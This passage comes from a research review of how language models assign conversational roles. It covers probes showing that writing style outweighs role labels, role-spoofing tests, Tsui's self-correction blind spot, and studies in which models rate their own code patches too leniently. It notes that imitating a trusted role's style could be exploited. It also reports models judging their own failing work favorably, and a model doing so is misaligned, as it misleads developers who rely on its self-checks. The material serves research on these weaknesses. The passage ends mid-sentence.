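where $h$ is the token's activations, and training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role. Before relying on a probe, the researchers required high accuracy on neutral passages it hadn't seen, and then on real, correctly labeled conversations, which it had never seen at all.

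They first applied the probes to one conversation about growing tomatoes, which gpt-oss-20b had with a user. They ran the same words through the model with correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole conversation inside a single user message. The figures are average probabilities from a middle layer:

| Text | Role measured | Correct labels | No labels | All under a user label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
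| Sounds like reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Sounds like a user | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Sounds like an assistant | Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 82% instead of 83% for the reasoning text without labels.)

In the first row, the probe's reading is almost the same whether the label is right, missing or wrong, even though the probe learned to detect only labels. When all the text was under a user label, the probe gave the reasoning text an average of only 2% for the user role.

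One conversation is a thin basis for a general claim, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 200 conversations and four models. This time they put the whole conversation under a tool label. The table shows the results for the users' own messages:

| Model | Read as user, under a user label | Read as user, under a tool label | Read as tool, under a tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
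| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style affects the probes' readings much more than the label does. The label lowers the user reading by only 3 to 12 points, whereas the middle column would be close to zero if the label decided the reading. Text in the assistant's style was even harder to shift, and its assistant reading was still 85% to 98% under the tool label.

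Position in the conversation also affects which role a model assigns to text. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabeled text has a system reading of nearly 100% near the start of a conversation, and the reading falls as the conversation goes on. A properly labeled system message inserted 100 tokens in had a system reading of only 5%. System messages normally come first, so early position is a good cue in practice, as style is.

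### Style or authorship?

The high readings for assistant-style text could reflect a model's recognition of its own writing, so style has to be distinguished from authorship. In the tomato conversation, gpt-oss-20b had written both the reasoning and the replies. For the larger test, the researchers had each model write new replies to the users' messages to measure how it treats its own voice.

The user-style text doesn't have this problem, because people wrote it. Ye and colleagues also tested passages in user messages that a different model had written in the style of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The probe gave these passages an average reasoning score of 79%, which fell to 29% after the other model rewrote them in plainer language with the same meaning. So style has an effect of its own, even when the model being tested wrote neither version.

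Someone who can imitate a trusted role may be able to exploit this.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "labeled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing, but their results don't quite establish this. Training the probe on identical passages prevents it from learning from style, though style could still affect its output later.

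Suppose a reasoning label adds 2 to the probe's score for reasoning, a user label subtracts 2, and a reasoning style adds 6. In the probe's training data, the style is the same under every label, so the probe learns to separate the labels by the difference of 4 between them. Reasoning-style text then scores 8 under a reasoning label and 4 under a user label. Both scores may be high enough for the probe to confidently classify the text as reasoning. But the model still has the information about the label, and another part of the network could read it along a different direction.

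The probes show that style and label shift the activations in overlapping directions, and that style shifts them more. A footnote in the paper similarly describes the two as the same feature only up to "overlapping linear projections". This is a weaker claim than saying the model can't tell them apart, but it is still quite surprising, because nothing about the training data forced the two effects to overlap.

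There is some evidence that the readings predict behavior. In one test, the researchers gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user messages contained conflicting instructions. They used the ratio of the system and user readings to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. This scored a moderate 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on the number of tokens. No one seems to have tested whether the readings also predict which factual claims a model believes.

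### Asking models who said what

A model's answers, like its activations, can provide evidence about which roles it perceives. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, quoted a few words from a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result, and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". This method can be used with some closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see.

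They distinguish content cues, which are the style and meaning of a message, from structural cues, which are the tokens around it. To test content cues, they put the text of several consecutive messages from a real conversation inside a single message and asked about a passage from the middle. For instance, a passage from a user might now appear in a tool result. To test structural cues, they filled the messages with random web text, so that the content gave no clue to the speaker, and added ordinary text that resembled the boundary between two messages.

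Both kinds of cue often misled the models, but their relative effect varied by model. Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes because of false structure but almost never because of content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes because of content than because of structure. The researchers caution that the results depend on how they worded the question and that a model may use different cues in different contexts, so it would be premature to rank the models on this basis.

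The structure test complicates both accounts. A model that identifies the speaker from a boundary and a role name is using the label in a sense, but it may treat text that only resembles a label as a real one. This differs both from relying on style in the way Ye and colleagues describe and from tracking the true label.

Edelman and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, as did Li and colleagues in the self-index study. It answered Edelman and colleagues' question correctly every time on ordinary conversations, and incorrectly every time when the content pointed to the wrong role. On Li and colleagues' neutral texts, where the content didn't point to any role, it had no self-index and almost never identified its own messages as its own. These results are what one would expect from a model that works out the speaker from the content. They don't prove it, because one study asks about tool results and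 the other about the model's own messages.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a cue can have a clear effect on its own and still be outweighed by a stronger one. The self-index study uses neutral text to hold style constant and varies the label, which tests whether the label has any effect when there is no other cue. The role probes are applied to text with a distinctive style, and they test which cue has more influence when label and style disagree.

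The probes work only if the first account is partly right. A probe trained on neutral text can learn to tell the labels apart only if they leave a trace in the activations, and the probes for all four models learned to do this. Ye and colleagues describe labels as weak offsets on top of a dominant effect of style, and the self-index study also describes the effect of the assistant label as an offset. The disagreement is about the size of the offset and which parts of the model use it.

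Both studies include gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. When the text is neutral, these two models are among the best at recognizing their own messages from the label. But when people's messages are placed under a tool label, the models' activations still look mostly like those for user text. This is perhaps less surprising given how little the user and system labels differed in the self-index study. If labels mainly separate the assistant from everyone else, a tool label can do little to override a user's style. That doesn't explain why a tool label also fails to override the assistant's style, so style must also be able to outweigh the stronger distinction between the assistant and everyone else.

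The two studies also differ in which tokens they examine. Li and colleagues applied their edits to one group of tokens at a time in the gpt-oss models and Qwen3.8-27B, and found that these models read the index mainly at the tokens that close a message. The role probes leave out those tokens and average over the words of the message. So gpt-oss-20b might represent a passage as reasoning while processing it, yet still use the closing tokens to answer correctly when asked who wrote it. Neither study asked the model who wrote text whose style and label disagree. The who-said-what test comes closest, but its published results leave out the gpt-oss models.

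### An experiment that would separate them

The missing experiment varies style and label independently and measures belief. An experimenter would take a false claim that the model can normally correct, write it once the way a user would and once the way a tool would, and deliver each version under both labels. That gives four override rates. An invented example shows how to read them:

| Invented override rates | User label | Tool label |
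|---|---|---|
| Written like a user's message | 30% | 34% |
| Written like a tool result | 46% | 50% |

Most comparisons of a user's claim with a tool's claim would set the top left cell against the bottom right one and find a difference of 20 percentage points. The other two cells show that only 4 of those points come from the label and 16 from the style. More generally, if $a_{s\ell}$ is the override rate for style $s$ under label $\ell$, with $u$ for user and $t$ for tool, the average effects are

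$$\text{label} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{ut} - a_{uu}) + (a_{tt} - a_{tu})\big], \qquad \text{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{tu} - a_{uu}) + (a_{tt} - a_{ut})\big].$$

The first number should be large and the second small if a model's beliefs depend on the role label, and the reverse if they depend on style. Both could also be near zero if the model tracks who is speaking but its belief in a claim depends on other things. A third version in neutral prose would show the label's effect when style gives no cue about the speaker, which would connect the experiment to the self-index study.

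An experiment on the role label would also have to keep position fixed, because position is a cue too. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that changing the source of a text normally changes its position, role and label together. They tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions. When a policy in the opening system or developer message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while gpt-oss followed the policy in most cases when it acted. If the same holds for factual claims, an experimenter who let position vary could get opposite results from the two model families and wrongly attribute the difference to the label.

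For the assistant role, the experimenter could also edit the self-index while leaving the text and the label unchanged. If removing the index made a model more likely to correct a false statement in an assistant message, that would be direct evidence that the index affects belief. This is plausible because other work has found an activation direction that affects error correction. However, published experiments that edit the self-index have only tested attribution, the guessing game and simple questions about content.

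The hardest part would be interpreting an effect of style. A line of structured data with a time and a decimal point looks like a measurement, so a sensible reader might trust it more than a casual remark even when they know who sent it. To distinguish this from confusion about the speaker, the experimenter should also ask the model where the claim came from. If the user typed the data, and the model believes it but attributes it to a tool, the model has probably mistaken the speaker. If the model correctly names the user and still believes the data, it has treated the format as evidence, which may be a mistake but not one about who is speaking.

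## Errors in the assistant's message: the case that the role suppresses correction

A language model writes one token at a time and reads back everything it has written, so a mistake early in a reply becomes part of the input for the rest. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described snowballing hallucinations, in which a model states something false and then tends to write text that agrees with it. Small chances of error also add up over a long reply. If every token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token reply would be error-free only 37% of the time, so a model that never corrected itself would get many long answers wrong.

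Researchers first studied this by asking models to review their own answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of that work, collects several negative results and finds that self-correction works mainly when reliable outside feedback is available. But a failed review doesn't by itself show whether the model knew too little to spot the mistake or knew enough but let it stand because it was in its own message.

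Tsui's Self-Correction Bench plants the same error in either the user's message or the assistant's. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently has the relevant knowledge, so a lack of knowledge would not explain a failure to correct it in the assistant's message.

### Three sets of planted errors

The simplest dataset, SCLI5 (short for "Self-correct Like I am 5"), has 286 questions that need no reasoning, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. The planted answer is off by one or picks the wrong option.

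GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school math problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote a correct solution to each so that one step contained a mistake. The mistake might be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or an arithmetic error. A second model then checked that the faulty reasoning led to a wrong answer, and Tsui dropped the six problems where it didn't.

The 448 problems in PRM800K-SC are harder, and their errors are realistic because a version of GPT-4 made them while solving the problems, rather than someone planting them. But they are still another model's errors when they appear in, for example, a Llama model's message.

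Tsui limited every reply to 1,024 tokens and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the model's final answer was correct. Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all gave the same verdict on 95.0% of a sample of 238 replies.

### The size of the blind spot

The self-correction blind spot is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the assistant's message})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

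Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 30% of the time when it is in the assistant's. Its blind spot is $1 - 0.30/0.80 = 0.625$, so it corrects 62.5% fewer errors when they are in the assistant's message. A value of 0 means the role makes no difference, and a negative value means the model is better at correcting the assistant's message. If the model never corrects the user's message, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

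Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy on each dataset and the blind spot implied by those averages:

| Dataset | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in assistant's message | Implied blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% |

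Individual models differ widely from the averages, especially on the easiest questions. With the error in the assistant's message, Llama 4 Scout still got 97.6% of SCLI5 right, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B got 0.4%. Size doesn't explain this, since the older and smaller Qwen2-7B got 60.1%.

Letting the model write more doesn't help much with errors in the assistant's message either. When Tsui raised the output limit to 4,096 tokens on PRM800K-SC, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 77.5% to 93.8% on errors in the user's message, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% on errors in the assistant's.

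Tsui also tested two closed models, at a time when Anthropic still allowed prefill on them:

| Model | Dataset | Correct, user's message | Correct, assistant's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SCLI5 | 82.2% | 69.2% | 0.157 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K-SC | 88.4% | 32.8% | 0.629 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | PRM800K-SC | 38.2% | 8.0% | 0.789 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SCLI5 | 99.7% | 42.7% | 0.572 |
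| Claude Sonnet 4 | GSM8K-SC | 97.4% | 65.5% | 0.328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM800K-SC | 87.7% | 57.6% | 0.344 |

On the last dataset, Haiku's and Sonnet's accuracies both fell by about 30 percentage points when the error moved to the assistant's message, but Haiku's blind spot is more than twice as large because it corrected fewer errors to begin with. The blind-spot ratio is a poor way to compare models whose abilities differ this much, so the two accuracies are worth reading alongside it.

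The effect also appears outside math. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of errors in the user's message but 9.6% of those in the assistant's. Three other open models without reasoning also had blind spots on these puzzles and on a set of logical deductions. The smallest blind spot was 0.328, for Llama-3.1-8B on the deductions. All of these problems have a single answer that the model can work out, whereas it can only check a false date or a wrong name against memory.

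### The training-data explanation

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data. People write polished example replies and prefer polished replies when comparing them, and synthetic data has the same style. The model therefore sees very few assistant messages with a mistake followed by a correction, and it learns to continue from whatever the assistant has already said.

Reasoning models, by contrast, are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The reward depends on the final answer, so an attempt that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that was right throughout. Text from these models is full of words such as "wait" and "but", and developers often use it to train other models.

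If this explanation is right, training on a small amount of such text should shrink the blind spot. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Two of the three test sets are mathematical, but more than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with math, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting errors rather than the math itself.

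The accuracies behind the 76.0% are less tidy:

| Dataset | User's message, before → after | Assistant's message, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, the model got worse at correcting the user's errors, which would shrink the blind spot even if self-correction had not improved. If its accuracy on those errors had stayed the same, the blind spot would have ended at 0.22 on SCLI5 and 0.44 on GSM8K-SC. That is still a large improvement, so most of the reduction came from better self-correction.

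Two larger-scale examples support the same conclusion. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing models on reasoning traces. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than those of the Llama models that Tsui used as baselines. On GSM8K-SC and PRM800K-SC, the 70-billion-parameter version did slightly better when the error was in the assistant's message than when it was in the user's.

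These experiments show that training on corrections can reduce the blind spot. They are weaker evidence that a lack of corrections caused it, because training can fix a problem that arose in some other way. Tsui also trained on a cut-down version of the same data, and the results suggested that the correction content produced much of the improvement. But the cut-down version still contained solutions that reject wrong options one by one, so it wasn't a clean control.

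### What "Wait" adds

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Average accuracy on errors in the assistant's message rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on SCLI5, from 18.3% to 79.6% on GSM8K-SC and from 20.0% to 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. Adding "But" or "However" also worked, though less well on the math problems.

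If the assistant role had made the model believe that one plus one is 3, one neutral word would probably not have changed that belief. More likely, the model could detect the error all along, and the assistant role made an objection unlikely. If so, the blind spot is evidence about how models respond after a false claim, but only weak evidence that they treat the assistant's claims as more credible.

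The benchmark contains only wrong statements, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct one. A model that reversed itself every time it read the word would score very well on it but be useless in practice.

### Steering along the conversational-role direction

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The same error produces different activations in the assistant's message than in the user's, and Tsui used the GSM8K-SC problems to compute a direction that captures this difference. Tsui then moved the activations along this conversational-role direction, towards the user version, while the model processed an error in the assistant's message, without changing the text.

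Steering at a strength of 3 raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8% on GSM8K-SC and from 2.0% to 13.4% on PRM800K-SC. On GSM8K-SC, a random direction of the same size had no effect, and the opposite direction reduced accuracy to zero. The steering direction came from a different dataset, so it isn't specific to one set of problems.

Steering recovers only part of the loss. Llama corrected 65.2% of the GSM8K-SC errors when they were in the user's message, so the edit closed about 38% of the gap for Llama, compared with 18% for Qwen. On SCLI5, steering in the opposite direction helped Qwen about as much as steering in the intended one. Llama improved by 35 points there, but steering in a random direction reduced its accuracy from 13.6% to zero, so the reported 49-point advantage over the random control overstates the benefit of steering.

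"Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction in either model, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui therefore distinguishes three requirements for self-correction: knowledge of the right answer, a role that allows correction, and a trigger such as "Wait".

### A spectral account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations and ask whether it grows as the model writes. If $h_t$ is the activations at step $t$, the matrix $J_t$ of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ describes how a small change at one step alters the next. Multiplying these matrices gives the total effect over $T$ steps:

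$$F_T = J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2\, J_1.$$ The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $F_T$, which says whether repeated application makes a disturbance grow or die out. Their main theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. A second theorem states that a marker such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative effect on the activations, $\kappa$, exceeds

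$$\kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The idea that errors grow along the sequence fits the older work on snowballing, but the theory has serious problems. First, it doesn't explain the role effect. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that an error in the user's message enters as fixed tokens, whereas the model's own error is a disturbance in its activations. But in Tsui's experiment, the experimenter wrote both errors as fixed tokens, and nothing in the definition of $F_T$ explains why one should grow and the other shouldn't.

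The model of the network is also doubtful, because it derives each step's activations from the previous step's through a residual connection. In a transformer, residual connections run between layers at a single token, and later tokens draw on all earlier ones through attention.

The threshold for markers, $\kappa^{*}$, is no use when $\rho \ge 1$, where the theory predicts a blind spot, because it is then zero or negative and any marker passes. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous there. They explain the success of "Wait" using $\rho = 0.95$, but by their first theorem there is no blind spot at that value. The proof of the threshold also derives $\kappa < \kappa^{*}$ and then reverses the inequality without a convincing reason.

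They conclude that models can acquire self-correction only through reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. Tsui's 76.0% reduction contradicts this conclusion because it came from supervised fine-tuning on traces with corrections. It doesn't strictly contradict their theorem, which covers only fine-tuning on error-free examples. One of the two models they count as trained by reinforcement learning is an R1-Distill model.

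Their data isn't a convincing replication either. The main table reports a blind spot of 64.5% for four models without intervention, but the rates they list for those models average 35.7%. The 64.5% figure exactly matches Tsui's average over 14 other models, and their 6.9% for "Wait" equals that average reduced by 89.3%. Until someone resolves these problems, the training-data explanation is the better supported of the two.

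### Role or turn position

The main weakness of the original experiment is that it changes role and turn position together, since the model starts a new reply only in the user version. Perhaps the assistant role doesn't suppress correction, and models are just less likely to object partway through a message than at the start of a new one.

The steering experiment can't settle this because it has the same problem. The steering direction comes from comparing the two versions, so it captures differences in both turn position and role. Turn position may matter, because under the strongest steering Llama sometimes wrote a new assistant header before correcting the error, as though the previous turn had ended.

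Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, come closer to testing turn position separately. They took math solutions that reasoning models had got wrong, kept the first part of each and had the model rewrite the rest. In one version, they added a few words to the assistant's message and let the model continue. In the other, they closed the assistant's message, put the same words in a new user message and let the model start a new reply. The model's earlier work stayed in the assistant role in both versions.

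Inside the assistant's message, "Wait", "Hmm", "turtle" and a request to try another way all gave success rates close to those with no added words. The same words in a user message worked much better. An empty user message also raised average accuracy above the ordinary baseline in all three models that Jeon and colleagues tested this way. Starting a new turn can therefore help even when the user message is empty and the earlier work stays in the assistant's message.

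This suggests that turn position explains part of the blind spot, but other factors may have contributed to the improvement. Jeon and colleagues chose where to cut each solution so that the model had a good chance of recovering, and the cut may often have removed the mistake. Some of the benefit probably also came from finishing within the token limit. The limit was a tight 8,192 tokens, and many solutions failed because they reached it. Closing the message ended the long reasoning, and the instruction that worked best was "Resolve this concisely." At three times the limit, the advantage over ordinary repeated attempts disappeared for both Qwen3 models, though DeepSeek's R1-Distill model kept a lead of 7.0 points.

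The failure of "Wait" here is compatible with Tsui's result because the models and errors were different. Tsui added the word to easy mistakes and tested models that rarely write it themselves. The reasoning models here already write it often and had already failed these problems once, so another "Wait" added little.

A direct test needs a third condition, in which the error is in a finished assistant message and a neutral user message follows. An invented example shows how it would work:

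| Where the planted error is | What the model does next | Correct (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished assistant message | Continues the message | 30% |
| Finished assistant message, then a neutral user message | Starts a new reply | 65% |
| User message | Starts a new reply | 80% |

The first and third rows give the blind spot of 0.625 from the earlier example. Of the 50-point difference between them, 35 points come from starting a new reply and only 15 from the role. With turn position fixed, the blind spot would be $1 - 0.65/0.80 = 0.19$. An experimenter should also add the neutral message to the user version, in case that message sounds like a hint that something is wrong.

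### The errors models actually make

A model can usually correct a planted error, but its own errors may be harder for it to spot. To test this, Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. Each model then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

The models had corrected none of these errors in place, so even a single correction in the user's message would give a blind spot of 1. The raw share is therefore more informative than the formula. At least 89% of the errors went uncorrected in either role, so changing the role would have helped with only a small minority. Some of those corrections may also be luck, since a model that retries a problem will sometimes get it right.

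Tsui treats the range as a lower bound on the mistakes that a model had the knowledge to catch. Without the olympiad-level math problems, the three models corrected slightly more, 10.5% to 12.5%. Two of the models also reviewed factual mistakes, which are closer to the claims that matter for trust. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76 and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of 130. These are old, small models, and a stronger one might know enough to catch more of its own errors. For these models, though, most mistakes seem to come from a lack of knowledge, and the 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how often the assistant role prevents correction in ordinary use.

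### Reasoning models and newer systems

The blind spot nearly disappears in reasoning models, and in some cases it is negative. Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison because they can run with or without reasoning. Across the three datasets, Qwen3-32B corrected an average of 4.5% of errors in the assistant's message with reasoning off and 89.4% with reasoning on. Many reasoning models object immediately. After an SCLI5 error, Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning-plus began its response with "Wait" 86% of the time.

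So the assistant role has no fixed effect on correction. Qwen3-32B has the same weights and is given the same error in both modes, but whether it corrects the error depends on which learned behavior the chat template triggers.

A separate experiment suggests the blind spot also depends on how far the error has propagated. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a model's own correct reasoning, cut the text off there and made the model continue. On school math problems, the error led to a wrong answer in only 12.4% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.9% for Gemma-2-9B. The same Llama model corrected only 1.9% of Tsui's GSM8K-SC errors in the assistant's message.

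The likely reason is that Tsui's solutions continue from the mistake to a wrong answer, whereas Jia and Mu ended theirs right after the faulty step and used only problems that the model had first solved. Gemma rarely pointed out the error, but in 94.5% of cases it ignored the changed step and got the right answer. Models followed errors more often when the task was hard for them. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama followed them in 65.5% of cases and a reasoning-trained R1-Distill model in 16.8%. The experiment didn't also put the errors in a user message, so it can't measure a role effect, but it does show that a model doesn't always follow a false step in the assistant's message.

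There is little evidence on newer systems. The newest models in Tsui's comparison date from May 2025, and Anthropic's current restrictions on prefill prevent outsiders from repeating the test on its latest models. Later work tends to build on the result without checking it. For example, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing a model's output in a fresh session, on the theory that the model will then treat the output as someone else's, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

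*SIRIS* (2026) tests current models but doesn't compare roles. Thirteen models decided whether to keep recommendations based on a flawed simulator, then reviewed their own decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations it had initially been wrong to drop. Current models can therefore reverse their earlier statements when asked, but some find it harder to tell which ones to keep.

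## Judging one's own work: the case that authorship matters more than the role

Tsui planted errors that the model had not written, and a model may treat its own text differently from text by others placed in the assistant turn. If so, experiments with planted text don't fully capture how a model treats its earlier statements.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having models rate code. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to judge something more favorably when the conversation implies that the model produced it. In their coding experiments, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Moving another model's code into the assistant's message usually changed the rating much less.

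### One patch in three places

The coding tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. A model receives an issue and the relevant files, and writes a patch in a single attempt. The researchers then run the project's own tests to see whether the patch works, so they can compare the result with the model's opinion. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong but plausible patches would be common.

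The model then rates the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline, the patch is in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn setup, it is in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn setup, the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.

Khullar and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well the ratings separate passing from failing patches. AUROC is the probability that a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a model's own patches, AUROC was 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. The ratings therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order at baseline and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn arrangement, where the model had just written the patch. For patches by another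 model, AUROC was 0.99 in both assistant arrangements.

Adding a point to every rating would not change AUROC, because the order would stay the same. The drop in AUROC therefore means that failing patches gained more than passing ones, and the individual ratings show the same pattern. A ceiling effect could explain part of this, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 has little room to rise.

In these figures, the model's ratings became less accurate only when it had written the patch and the patch was in the assistant's message. It rated its own patches accurately when they were in a user message, and it rated another model's patches accurately when they were in the assistant's message. Neither authorship nor the role was enough on its own to make the model lenient.

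### Which model rated which patches?

The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. In the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the rater for all of these figures, but in the caption of the matching plot, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code. If the caption is right, the comparison between a model's own patches and another model's patches also involves a change of rater, and Sonnet might simply be the steadier judge. This doesn't affect the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 for a model's own patches, because the same model does the rating in both cases.

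The paper is also inconsistent about same-turn results for code by other authors. According to the methods section, there are none, because reasoning models don't allow the necessary prefill. But the results section includes one, the AUROC of 0.99, which is the least certain of the figures.

Better evidence on authorship comes from a grid in which the models rated each other's patches as well as their own. For each pair, Khullar and colleagues computed how much the average rating rose from the baseline arrangement to the assistant arrangement. The largest rises were mostly in cases where a model rated its own patches. This held for ratings of both correctness and security risk, and it doesn't depend on the disputed caption.

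In some settings outside code, the assistant role alone can shift ratings, even when the rater didn't write the material. With essays by other authors, the role made three of the ten models more lenient and seven stricter.

Readers raised two further doubts in the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*. One noticed that nearly every other model seemed to rate GPT-5's patches worse than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. That is hard to reconcile with ratings that separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, unless the smaller model's patches really were better. Another asked whether some of the leniency comes from the patch appearing twice in the conversation. An experimenter could check this by repeating the patch inside the user message in the baseline condition.

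Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for private reasoning before it rated the security of a patch, and found no consistent change in the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest this happens because the conversation then looks less like one the model produced, which is plausible but untested.

Developers often have a model check its own work. If they have tested it only on other models' output, it may be a less reliable checker than it looks.

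### A different bias: self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor text in its own style, wherever that text appears. Researchers measure it by putting different texts in the same place and seeing which one the model favors. It is easily confused with self-attribution bias, which they measure by keeping the text the same and changing where it appears.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), three models scored summaries of articles. All three favored their own summaries most strongly over human-written ones, which they also distinguished from their own most easily. One explanation is that a model's own text consists of words to which it assigns high probability, and it may score text higher for being familiar.

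Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model's text may deserve its high scores and because reviewers differ in strictness. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes research agents that reviewed each other's papers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was the harshest reviewer of every agent's papers, and Kimi Code was the most generous. Kimi Code was at least as generous to its competitors as to itself, but its reviews of its own papers, read alone, might have looked like self-preference.

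Self-preference doesn't explain the code results. If models favored their own style of code, they would also have rated their own patches leniently when those patches appeared in a user message, but the grid of ratings shows very little of that.

### Saying who wrote it

In a conversation, the role implies who wrote a text. Researchers can also state the author explicitly in the prompt, for example by asking the model to rate "your action" or another model's action. Khullar and colleagues tried both wordings, and a third that didn't mention an author, on identical insecure patches in the baseline arrangement. Each model's average ratings under the three wordings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, while implied authorship produced much larger shifts. They tested these wordings only on security ratings, so the result may not hold for correctness ratings.

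Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to have found the opposite. To remove style altogether, they had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then rated their own and one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence.

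Chae and colleagues found that the models showed no overall preference for their own selections when they weren't told who had made each one. This analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Describing a selection as the judge's own raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with attributing it to another model, and it made no difference whether the description was true. All ten models gave higher scores to work described as their own.

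The two findings are closer in size than they look. The shift of 0.43 that Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of the range of their 1-to-7 scale, and the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues treat as small is 5% of the range of theirs. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the overall score shifted by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range, and scores for feasibility fell. A statement of authorship probably has a small effect on judgments of taste, and the code ratings could easily contain an effect of the same size.

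Telling a model who wrote a text can also affect which answer it gives. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven models abandoned their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, when the prompt described a counterargument as the model's own earlier output. The counterargument was otherwise the same. The increase was a negligible 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B but well above the average for others.

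### How could a model respond to authorship?

In the previous-turn arrangement, the experimenters insert a recorded patch into the assistant's message, even when the rating model wrote it. The format is the same whoever wrote the patch, so whatever makes the model more lenient towards its own patch must be in the text of the patch.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a signal that could do this. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions,

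$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

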